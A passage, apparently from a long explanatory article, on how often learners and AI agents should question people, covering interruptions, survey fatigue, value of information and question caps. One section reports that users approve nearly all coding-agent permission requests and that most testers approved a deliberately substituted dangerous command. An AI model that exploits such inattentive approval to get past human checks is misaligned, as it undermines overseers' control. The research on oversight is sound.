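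| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, people finished the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and they made no more errors. Mark and colleagues think they sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this led to more stress, frustration and effort. Measuring only completion time would miss these effects. Questions on the same topic as the emails were about as stressful as unrelated ones, so a learner can't assume that a relevant question will cause little stress.

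People can't always make up the time they lose to interruptions. Conard and Marsh, in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, had 110 students do a jigsaw puzzle. Those who worked undisturbed were 26% faster than those with one interruption and 30% faster than those with several, so most of the slowdown seems to have come from the first interruption. People may be able to make up time on an email by shortening it, but they can't leave pieces out of a puzzle.

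In offices, people can take much longer to return to a task. Mark (2008) reported that office workers resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. They worked on about two other things on average before going back, so the figure doesn't measure recovery from a single question. It does suggest how long the delay can be when a question leads someone to turn to other work.

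If interruptions take up a lot of time, a learner may do better to ask more questions on fewer occasions. Finding the flat-hunter's cut-off in a list of 1,000 flats by repeated halving takes ten questions. If each answer takes three seconds and each interruption adds a minute, ten separate questions take ten and a half minutes. The learner could instead ask about nine flats spread evenly over the list, then nine more within the remaining range, then the last ten. That makes 28 questions but only three interruptions, and takes about four and a half minutes. Asking about all 1,000 flats at once would need only one interruption, but the answers would take 50 minutes.

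Asking questions all at once may also suit people better than coming back later with more. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a single 30-minute survey with the same survey split into two 15-minute parts. The single survey had the higher response rate.

### A robot that keeps asking

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) studied how often a learner should ask questions when a person is already trying to teach it. Their 24 participants taught a robot named Simon rules about pairs of paper shapes. For example, a "house" was any pink triangle above any square. Participants laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking whether they did.

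Each person taught one rule to a robot that asked no questions, then three more to robots that asked questions at different times. One robot asked after every example that the person labelled. Another asked only when the person's own examples were adding little. A third waited for the person to say, "Simon, do you have any questions?" The robots phrased their questions as requests, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?", which people were free to ignore.

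The figures in the table come from Cakmak's 2012 thesis, which covers the same experiment in more detail. The last two rows are ratings from 1 to 7.

| | No questions | After every example | Sometimes | On request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who taught the exact rule | 6 of 24 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Minutes taken | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Questions asked, on average | – | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Share of questions answered | – | 79% | 69% | 66% |
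| Enjoyment | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Control (7 = robot in control) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Questions made the teaching much more successful, although the differences in time were not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone first taught the robot without questions. Each way of asking was also always paired with the same rule, and some rules may have been easier to teach than others.

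Asking fewer questions did little harm. People answered about five questions from the robot that always asked and about two from the one that sometimes asked, but nearly all of them taught both robots the exact rule. Between questions, they chose useful examples themselves.

On average, people rated the robot that always asked as the easiest to teach. One person liked not having to think. Others complained that it "constantly asked questions" or made them feel unnecessary, so people can find a robot easy to teach and still be annoyed by it. When people had to choose between the robot that sometimes asked and the one that waited for permission, two-thirds chose the one that waited.

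People answered a smaller share of the questions when the robot, Simon, asked fewer of them, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. The main reason seems to be that many of those questions were useless. Simon could ask people to change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for an intermediate pair whose label it could already predict. Such pairs made up 7% of the questions when Simon always asked and 26% when it asked only sometimes.

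Cakmak's breakdown implies that people answered about 84% and 87% of the informative questions from these two robots, but only about 9% and 17% of the uninformative ones. Some people tested Simon on the pair it had requested and found that it could already answer correctly. An uninformative question therefore takes the person's time and may also give them a reason to ignore the next one.

A question is worse still when people don't recognise it as one. In an earlier trial, Simon asked by pointing and by changing the colour of its ears. Five of the seven people who taught this version misread the gestures, and some thought that red ears meant anger. They took 32 minutes on average, compared with 25 for two people whose robot asked nothing, and taught the rules less accurately. The groups were tiny, but a puzzling signal could plausibly slow someone down.

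### Long surveys and tired people

Survey researchers have studied fatigue for longer than robot designers have, and in many more people. The clearest evidence comes from surveys that randomize the order of questions, so that some people answer a given question early and others late. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (2023) describes such surveys in rural Liberia and Malawi, which took two and a half hours on average. An extra hour made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip a question. The skipped questions also distorted the totals. Reported food spending fell by 25% for each hour later that people were asked about it.

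Fatigue can make people report less when each answer leads to further questions. In a survey of rural households described by IFPRI, a food policy research institute, people were asked several questions about each work activity they mentioned. The researchers varied the order in which they asked about household members. People reported fewer activities for the members they were asked about later, especially women and young people.

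An adaptive learner can create the same incentive. If "Do you have any allergies?" leads to five more questions after a yes and none after a no, a tired guest has a reason to say no. Errors like these all bias the results in the same direction, so asking more people or averaging more answers will not remove them.

Other surveys have found much less decline. Hanson and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 4,000 Austrian households, half with 274 questions and half with 182. The invitations said that these would take about 50 and 35 minutes, though both took about ten minutes longer. The response rate was 34% for the long version and 38% for the short one. Respondents to the two versions skipped about the same number of the questions that both shared, gave equally varied answers to a set of questions near the end, and were equally willing to hear from the researchers again. *Longer interviews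 may not affect subsequent survey participation propensity* (Lynn, 2014) describes a large randomised experiment that also gives little reason to think that a long interview makes people less likely to take part in the next one.

The people who would have minded most may never have started. Hanson and colleagues cite a web survey in Croatia in which 75% of people started when the invitation gave a length of ten minutes, but only 62% when it gave 30. In the same survey, people gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to later questions. Everyone who received the Austrian questionnaire got €5 in cash, and a voucher for €10 or €25 if they completed it, whereas few users of a learning program are paid to answer its questions.

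The quality of people's answers seems to decline particularly slowly when the questions ask for comparisons. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose repeatedly between two options that differ in several features. Political scientists asked 4,921 Mechanical Turk workers to make 30 choices in a row between imaginary candidates for US president, far more than most such experiments require. The candidates' features still affected the final choices, which would not have happened if people had begun to click at random. A candidate's party changed their chance of being picked by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. The effect of education fell from 19 points to 15 and then 14 over the same choices.

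Most of that decline came right after the first choice, so early that fatigue is unlikely to be the cause. Another 1,613 people from a different survey panel gave similar results. But Mechanical Turk workers have a lot of practice with surveys, and most Americans have views about presidential candidates. Choosing between two profiles is also easier than recalling everything a household spent on food. The experiments are evidence against any fixed rule that people tire after 10 or 20 questions, but they provide little evidence about hours of difficult recall.

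### What a tired person's answer is worth

A learner can check for fatigue by repeating an earlier question. If a person gives the wrong answer to a yes/no question with probability p, and the errors are independent, two answers to the same question agree with probability

(1 − p)² + p².

An error rate of 5% gives 90.5% agreement and an error rate of 20% gives 68%. A fall from about 90% to about 70% during a session would therefore suggest that the error rate had roughly quadrupled. The check misses errors that people repeat, and it counts a change of mind as an error. It also uses up questions, so a learner with only one user can't measure agreement very precisely.

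By the formula for noisy answers, a yes/no answer carries at most 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.28 bits at 20%. If tiredness raises a person's error rate from 5% to 20%, each answer can carry less than half as much information, and it takes at least as long to give. Ten answers from a fresh flat-hunter could supply about 7.1 of the 10 bits the learner needs to find the cut-off. The remaining 2.9 bits would take about four more answers if the flat-hunter stayed fresh, but about ten if their error rate had risen to 20%. It might be quicker to stop and ask the last four questions the next day.

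The extra questions can do harm if the learner doesn't account for the change in error rate. Suppose it gives two hypotheses equal probability and asks a question that separates them. If it still assumes a 5% error rate, one answer raises the probability of the favored hypothesis to 95%, and a second answer that agrees raises it to 99.7%. At the true error rate of 20%, those probabilities should be 80% and 94%. The learner would then stop too early and be wrong in about one in 17 such cases, instead of the one in 362 implied by the 5% rate.

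### Asking for permission

The questions so far have asked for information the learner lacked. A coding agent also asks for permission, for example to run a command or change a file. It has already chosen the action and asks so that the person can stop it if the action is harmful. To answer well, the person has to read the command and work out what it would do. Saying yes without reading takes one keystroke and lets the work continue.

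Users of the coding agent Claude Code accepted 93% of its approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The company says people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem it calls "approval fatigue".

A careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan is more like an equivalence question, because it sets out a whole course of action and the user can point to the part that is wrong. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.19 bits on average when people say yes 97% of the time, and up to 0.96 bits when they say yes 61% of the time.

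Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the command in a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

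An approval from people this inattentive gives the agent almost no information about whether a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.9%.

Some testers may have been less careful than usual because the code was not their own. Those who had seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

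Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about certain shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests altogether. This is probably a better measure of annoyance than a rating, because these users gave up some protection to avoid the questions.

### What people gain from being asked

Answering can also help the person who answers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said at an event covered in Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026) that Claude's clarifying questions are a way of "forcing a person to engage their brain more and claim some agency back". He added that future chatbots might hold back a response until users had contributed their own ideas, though Anthropic had no plans for this.

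The robot experiment gives this idea some support. People said Simon's questions brought up combinations of shapes they had forgotten or never considered. The questions also showed them how much the robot had learned. After teaching the robot that asked nothing, people estimated its accuracy at 88% when it was 78%, so many stopped too soon. With the robots that asked, their estimates were four to six points too low, so they taught for longer than necessary but left fewer gaps.

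These people knew the rule from the start and only had to convey it, but someone looking for a flat may still be working out what they want. A question about a third-floor flat without a lift might make them realise that they would pay more to avoid the stairs. That would be useful to them even if they never told the learner. The GATE experiment is consistent with this, since people became less sure that they had described their preferences fully once they saw specific cases.

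But questions don't always make people think harder. One person said the robot that asked a question after every example "turned my brain off". In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered two clarifying questions spent less time checking the advice that followed. Choosing between two ready-made options may take too little thought to have the effect Clark describes.

If the thinking is what helps, a designer can't simply aim for the lowest NASA-TLX score, because a confusing question and one that makes someone reconsider what they want may both get a high rating for mental demand. Even a useful question can be unwelcome to someone in a hurry, and Semafor doubts that users want more friction. A designer can let people decide when they have time for questions, as the robot that waited for permission did. People enjoyed teaching that robot most.

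## How many questions to allow

Ten answers are enough to find the flat-hunter's exact cut-off, but the last few may not be worth the trouble. A designer can set the learner's question limit in three ways.

A *fixed cap* limits the number of questions. With a cap of five, halving leaves at most 32 of the 1,001 possible cut-offs. A *target accuracy* lets the learner ask until its estimate is close enough. If a range of ten possible cut-offs is close enough, the learner stops after seven questions, when at most eight remain.

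The third way is a stopping rule under which the learner asks a question only while its *value of information* exceeds its cost. This value is the expected improvement in the learner's decision from asking the question, before subtracting the cost. Suppose each flat the learner misjudges is a loss of one unit to the flat-hunter, and each question has a cost of three. If k cut-offs are equally likely, guessing the middle one misjudges about k/4 flats on average. A question that halves the range first reduces that to about k/8, so the question is worth about k/8 units. With about 1,000 cut-offs at the start, the first question is worth about 125 units, the sixth about four and the seventh about two, so the learner stops after six.

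### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel for someone. It is 70% sure they want the Station Hotel, and the only other possibility is the Park Hotel. A wrong booking costs 10 units, so booking the Station Hotel without asking has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. A truthful answer to "Which of the two do you want?" would reduce this to zero, so the answer is worth 3 units. The agent should ask if the question costs the person 1 unit, but book without asking if it costs 4.

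In general,

value of information = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now,

where the first term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

An answer is worth less if it may be wrong. If the person misreads the question and names the wrong hotel with probability e, a booking that follows their answer is wrong with the same probability, so the answer is worth (0.3 − e) × 10 units. That is 2 units at an error rate of 10% and nothing at 30%, when the agent does just as well by booking the Station Hotel without asking. An answer with a 30% error rate still provides 0.10 bits of information, but that information doesn't improve this booking.

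Information gain and value can differ much more than this. If the person is equally likely to arrive before or after six o'clock, asking which yields one bit of information. But if both hotels have a night porter, the answer doesn't affect the booking, so the question has zero value.

A question with very little information gain can be worth a lot. Suppose a cook thinks there is a 1% chance that a guest can't eat peanuts. The loss would be 1,000 units from serving peanut sauce to such a guest, and 20 from making a different sauce. Without asking, the cook does best to serve the peanut sauce, with an expected loss of 10. If the cook asks, and makes the other sauce only when necessary, the expected loss falls to 0.2. The question's expected information gain is only 0.08 bits, but asking it reduces the expected loss by 9.8 units.

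Asking about a fact may not improve a decision, even if the fact affects the outcome. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet factory that wants the most profitable blend of ingredients. Its records contain an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so knowing the true price would not improve the plan.

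The value of asking also depends on what happens if the agent doesn't ask. If the person can correct a wrong booking at a cost of 2 units, booking without asking costs only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units on average, so a question that costs 1 unit is no longer worth asking.

### Looking further than the next question

The calculation so far assumes that the learner acts as soon as it has the answer. A learner that always assumes this is *myopic*.

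*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes an early system of this kind, which helped pregnant women decide whether to have a prenatal test. The program started from the preferences of other women. It then asked each woman whether she would prefer a particular outcome for sure or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at given odds, always choosing the question with the highest value of information. It stopped when the expected loss from making a recommendation immediately, compared with the best choice for that woman, fell below a threshold. This threshold sets a target accuracy for the quality of the decision rather than for how much the learner knows.

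Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the recorded preferences of 51 women. Although the model had 108 possible outcomes, the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose threshold, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a strict one. The hardest cases took 16 questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the loose threshold and 0.001 to 0.015 with the strict one. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary.

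They also proved that the most valuable question of this form is always at a point where two courses of action are equally good. Similarly, if a hotel breakfast costs €20 extra, the agent should ask whether breakfast is worth €20 to the person. A yes to "Is it worth €10?" would leave the choice open.

A myopic learner can stop too early, because a question may be worthless alone but valuable with a follow-up. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example, retold here with villages. Six villages surround a lake. A traveller likes two neighbouring villages and dislikes the other four, but the learner doesn't know which two. Visiting a village the traveller likes is worth 0.95, and visiting any other village is worth 0.05. Each of six tours goes to one of two neighbouring villages, chosen by a coin toss. The traveller could also go to a city, which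 is worth 0.75 for certain.

Without any questions, each tour is worth 0.35 on average, so the learner recommends the city. Suppose it asks whether the traveller likes village 1. If they say yes, two pairs of villages remain possible. A tour of either pair is worth 0.95 if the traveller likes both villages and 0.50 if they like only village 1, or 0.725 on average, which is still less than the city. If they say no, the best tour is worth 0.50. Neither answer changes the recommendation, so the question has no value to a myopic learner. The same is true of the other villages by symmetry, so the learner asks nothing and recommends the city.

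At most three questions would identify the right pair and raise the result from 0.75 to 0.95. Each question costs 0.02 in Boutilier's example, so the total cost would be at most 0.06 for a gain of 0.20.

Boutilier's solution is to calculate the value of everything the learner currently knows, including what it could still find out. This value is the larger of two numbers:

- the expected result of the best decision now
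- the average value of what the learner would know after the best question, minus the cost of asking it.

Because the second number includes the value of any later questions, the learner can tell when a follow-up would be worth asking. Theorists call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The learner makes a series of choices that depend on something hidden, here the person's preferences, which it can infer only from the answers.

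Such a problem can rarely be solved exactly, because the learner would have to consider every series of questions and answers. Boutilier's program approximated the values in advance. On a computer of the time, this took more than three hours for a problem with only four outcomes, but choosing each question then took a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Looking only two or three questions ahead takes less computation, and two would be enough to get the learner started in the example with the villages.

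The value of a question can also fall as the learner finds out more. In one task, Tang and colleagues had an agent plan rides for two vehicles and measured how much a missing fact could harm the plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent that knew only the records, the fact that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00 scored 0.353, and a 25-minute limit on rides scored 0. For an agent that knew everything except the fact in question, the return time scored 0.007 and the ride limit scored 0.141. A list of questions ranked only at the start will therefore go out of date.

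### Stopping without probabilities

A learner that has just met someone may have no good basis for saying it is 70% sure. It can instead keep a range of possible values for each option and consider the worst case. The *regret* of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best decision would have been. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the learner recommends the option whose largest possible regret, given the answers so far, is smallest.

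Suppose the Station Hotel is worth between 4 and 9 to the person, and the Park Hotel between 6 and 8. Booking the Station Hotel could lead to a regret of 4, if it is worth 4 and the Park Hotel is worth 8. Booking the Park Hotel could lead to a regret of at most 3, so the learner recommends that one. If the learner first asks whether the Station Hotel is worth more than 7, it recommends the Station Hotel after a yes and the Park Hotel after a no, and the regret is at most 1 in both cases.

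In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier let the learner ask questions until the worst-case regret falls to a level the designer has chosen. The designer doesn't need any probabilities. The regret is guaranteed not to exceed the chosen level as long as the true values lie within the ranges.

Looking only one question ahead causes trouble here too. Suppose there are three hotels, each worth anything from 0 to 10, so that the regret could be 10 whichever the learner books. The learner considers asking whether the first hotel is worth more than 5. A yes would reduce the largest possible regret to 5, but a no would leave it at 10, because the learner would still know nothing about the other two. Every other question about a single hotel also has an answer that leaves it at 10, so a learner that judges questions by their worst answer asks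 nothing.

Wang and Boutilier avoided this by weighting the improvement from each answer by how likely the answer is, which worked considerably better than judging each question by its worst answer. Their method reintroduces some probabilities, but only to choose the questions. If the probabilities are wrong, the learner may ask more questions than it needs to, but the guarantee still holds.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, compared further ways to choose questions. Always halving the widest range had the best theoretical guarantee. In practice, asking about the ranges that affected the current recommendation worked much better, because the learner asked fewer questions about preferences that didn't affect the choice.

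### Value-of-information rules for language models

Several teams have recently applied the value of information to language-model agents. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a model estimate the probability of each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, the model also predicted how likely each answer was and how it would change those estimates. The agent asked the question whose value most exceeded its cost, and acted when no question was worth asking.

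One test was a version of Twenty Questions with unequal stakes. Identifying the right animal out of 100 earned 1 point, and identifying the right disease out of 15 earned 10. Near the point where an agent using a confidence threshold would have stopped, the agent using the value-of-information rule kept asking about diseases for several more rounds, because a wrong answer would forfeit 10 points instead of 1.

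The table shows the scores of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, after subtracting the cost of its questions. The alternatives were to ask a fixed number of questions or to ask until the model reached a certain confidence. The researchers tried nine settings of these alternatives, and the table gives the best one for each cost, chosen with hindsight.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the alternative was |
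|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Ask five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Ask nothing |

No single alternative was best throughout, which is the main argument for a rule that takes the cost into account. But at the highest cost, the agent asked questions when it should have asked none, so it must have expected more from the answers than it got. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Across all their experiments, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

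Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the value of information with information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, an agent that asked based on information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty was low enough both answered about as well as a third that followed the value of information. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, those two agents asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the third.

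They also let the simulated users correct a wrong answer afterwards, as with the hotel booking that the person can change. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the total number of questions and corrections only for the value-of-information agent. The other agents kept asking as if every answer were final, so the corrections added to their total. The value-of-information method looks only one question ahead, which its designers name as a limitation.

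Agents without such a rule are poor at telling which questions matter. Tang and colleagues gave four recent models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference, such as a deadline for a vehicle that would be back in time anyway. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Without the missing facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 5% to 28% when they had them.

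### What a cap saves and what it loses

A cap on the number of questions needs none of these estimates. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested caps on eight language models in four domains. The models served customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, and helped people shop online. The customers started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Questions that company policy required, such as identity checks, did not count towards the cap.

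To measure what the questions cost the customer, Zhang and colleagues defined a *user-attention cost*. Each question costs

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10),

where r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how much it is worth asking, from 0 to 10. A second language model gives both scores. It gives a high v only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the customer can supply it. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 costs 1.4 units. An equally clear question about something the customer has already said might have a v of 0, and would cost 2.2. The cost of a conversation is the sum over its questions.

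Two professional annotators checked this measure by comparing 60 pairs of conversations in which the agent had asked the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The score for v alone matched their judgments almost as often, 73.6% of the time, while the number of words in the questions matched only 56.7% of the time, not much better than chance. Pointless questions therefore seem to tire people more than long ones, though the annotators only read the conversations and didn't answer the questions themselves.

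The table shows the averages for the eight models. The reward is the score for completing the task, out of 100.

| Cap | Cut in attention cost | Reward | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No cap | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

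The fourth column makes the caps look better than they are because it includes points the agents would have earned without asking questions. Asking added only about 14 of the 49 points, and a cap of one question loses half of that gain.

Whether a cap on questions is worthwhile depends on how much a person values their attention. Without a cap, a conversation used 4.4 units of attention on average. A cap of three questions saved about 1.6 units and lowered the reward by 2.8 points, or about 1.8 points for each unit saved. This is the *break-even valuation*, which Zhang and colleagues round to two points. The cap is better only for someone who would give up more than two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

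The best cap also depends on the model. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the others. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a unit of attention is worth three points, the three most efficient questioners did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. These results favour giving poor questioners a lower cap than good ones.

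A question limit caps the number of messages an agent can send, but the agent can ask several questions in one message. In the shopping tasks, agents asked for about two missing requirements per message.

Telling the models to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%. Having the agent review each question before sending it did help. The agent kept a record of everything the customer had said and used it to approve the question, replace it with a better one or drop it. With the same caps, this reduced the attention cost by another 13%, while the average reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. The review removed 20% of the questions with a v of 4 or less but only 5% of those with a v of 8 or more. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike, and the agents got lower rewards than plain capped agents at the same attention cost.

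In the shopping tasks, the review also sometimes led the agent to drop questions it should have asked, because the agent mistook the options listed on a product page for the customer's preferences. Asking too few useful questions was a bigger problem in these tasks than asking too many useless ones, since even the agents without a cap found out only 31% of what the customers wanted.

The caps worked less well for research tasks, where the user knew between 2 and 20 further clues and revealed them one at a time. Caps of one to eight questions reduced the attention required from the user by only 15.6% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points. When each unit of attention was counted as a loss of three points, the caps did no better than unlimited questions.

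A language model played every customer in these experiments, and real people might answer differently. With GPT-6-Astra and a cap of one question, the review raised the reward by 11.7 points when the simulated customers said only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the original instructions for these tests. Tang and colleagues found that after an agent proposed an unworkable plan, 43% of replies from 19 human participants left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. A cap that allows enough questions for simulated users may therefore be too low for real people.

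### When more questions make things worse

Another answer never makes an ideal learner's decisions worse on average, because the learner can ignore it. The value of information is therefore never negative, and only the cost of asking can make a question a bad idea. Language models are not ideal learners. The coding agents that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested sometimes did worse with more answers, and a June 2026 study found the same with customer-service agents.

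*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to ask simulated customers questions on behalf of an agent, and varied its budget, the maximum number of questions it could ask. The agent's success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at a mid-sized budget, then levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. Raising the budget from 6 to 16 also cut the average number of steps per task from 26.5 to 23.6. Beyond 16, the average rose to 25.1 and the agent was no more successful.

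Deng and colleagues think the extra questions and answers cluttered the conversation and distracted the agent. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks, so each one changes the success rate by two percentage points. Stronger agents may also cope better with a cluttered conversation than these, which failed at most of the tasks however many questions they were allowed.

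In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) studied asking too many questions in longer tasks. They took instructions for office work, coding and using online tools, and removed details to make 285 incomplete versions. They then ran agents on each one to see whether the missing details mattered. Without them, the agents always failed some tasks, sometimes failed others, and still completed the rest. Asking about a missing detail in the last group takes up the user's time without helping the agent succeed.

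When the agents could ask a simulated user questions, they recovered much of the success they had lost, but seldom all of it. GPT-5.2 asked far more often than the other models. It improved a great deal, and did as well on the coding tasks as it had with complete instructions, but it gained much less per question than Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Unnecessary questions, badly chosen questions and misunderstood answers were among the failures that varied most between models.

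However, a low gain per question doesn't prove that a model asks too much. An agent that asks one excellent question has a higher average than an agent that asks the same question and then two good ones. A model asks too much when its last question isn't worth the effort of answering, which depends on the user. Pu and colleagues told some agents that they were working for a readily available supervisor and others that they were working for a busy executive. The agents asked the supervisor more questions, so they can adjust to some extent to how busy the user is if somebody tells them.

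### How often agents ask in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that use Anthropic's models through its public interface. This study produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that Claude Code asks questions more often than its users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to a summary from CFA UK. TechRadar adds that Claude Code asked about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones.

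A value-of-information rule would produce the same pattern if complex requests are easier to misunderstand and mistakes in them take longer to undo. But complex tasks may also take longer, which gives the agent more chances to ask.

According to a summary by Darwin AI, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% were to request diagnostic information and 13% were to clarify a vague request. When people interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context. It probably should have asked for some of that context. The figures don't show how many of its own questions were worth interrupting the user for.

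### When the learner misjudges its own uncertainty

A target accuracy and a value-of-information rule both depend on the learner's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the hotel agent believes that it is 95% sure, but it is right only 70% of the time. It calculates that an answer is worth 0.5 units, so if a question costs 1 unit, it books without asking. This costs 3 units on average, so overconfidence wastes 2 units per booking compared with asking. Now suppose the agent believes that it is 70% sure but is right 95% of the time. It asks a question for 1 unit when booking straight away would have cost 0.5 on average, so underconfidence wastes only 0.5 units per booking.

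With a target accuracy of 90%, the agent makes the same two mistakes. The target also has to suit the stakes. Suppose the user answers truthfully. If a wrong booking is 10 times as bad as having to answer a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If a wrong booking is 100 times as bad, it should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. No single target suits both cases, but a value-of-information rule adjusts to each.

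| | What the designer needs to know | If the learner is overconfident | If the learner is underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | How many questions such tasks usually need | It may stop long before the cap | It uses up the cap and then acts |
| Target accuracy | How much error is acceptable | It stops too early | It may go on asking indefinitely |
| Value of information | What each mistake and each question costs | It usually asks too little | It usually asks too much |

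A cap protects people from too many questions, but an overconfident agent with a cap of three can still ask none. A designer could prevent this by requiring a question before any costly action, which would have saved the overconfident hotel agent 2 units per booking. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but it fails in a similar way if the learner's ranges are too narrow to include the true value.

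When Zhang and colleagues added a value-of-information rule to a cap in tests with three GPT models, the agents did worse, even though a cap should limit the damage from bad estimates. They asked about as many questions as agents with only a cap, but the questions were less useful, and the agents earned 4.6 fewer points while using the same amount of attention. In an earlier run without the cap, the rule's estimates of how useful a question would be had shown no correlation with the scores for v.

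This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' good results, because their agents chose from a known list of animals or diseases, with a known reward for each correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' agents had to make up their own list of up to five things the customer might want. Their rule also measured how much more certain the agent would become, rather than how much better it would do the task. A value-of-information rule is therefore a good choice when the designer can list the possibilities and say how bad each mistake would be, and a plain cap is safer for vague requests.

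A designer can also test the learner's confidence estimates before relying on them. Among past requests where the learner was about 90% sure, it should have been right about nine times in ten. If it was right only seven times in ten, a rule based on those estimates will make it stop asking questions too soon.

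## When several learners share one person

A question limit that suits one learner can fail when several learners share a person, because each question can make the others wait. Suppose four agents are each stuck on one question, and a person takes two minutes to answer each question. If each agent had its own person, each would wait two minutes, for a total of eight. If they share one person, they wait two, four, six and eight minutes, for a total of 20.

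A cap of one question per agent would change nothing here, since no agent asks more than one. The cap also does not account for timing. Answering the first of four waiting questions delays the other three agents by two minutes each, whereas answering a question when no one else is waiting delays no one. A value-of-information rule also leaves out these delays if it counts only the asking agent's gain and the burden on the person.

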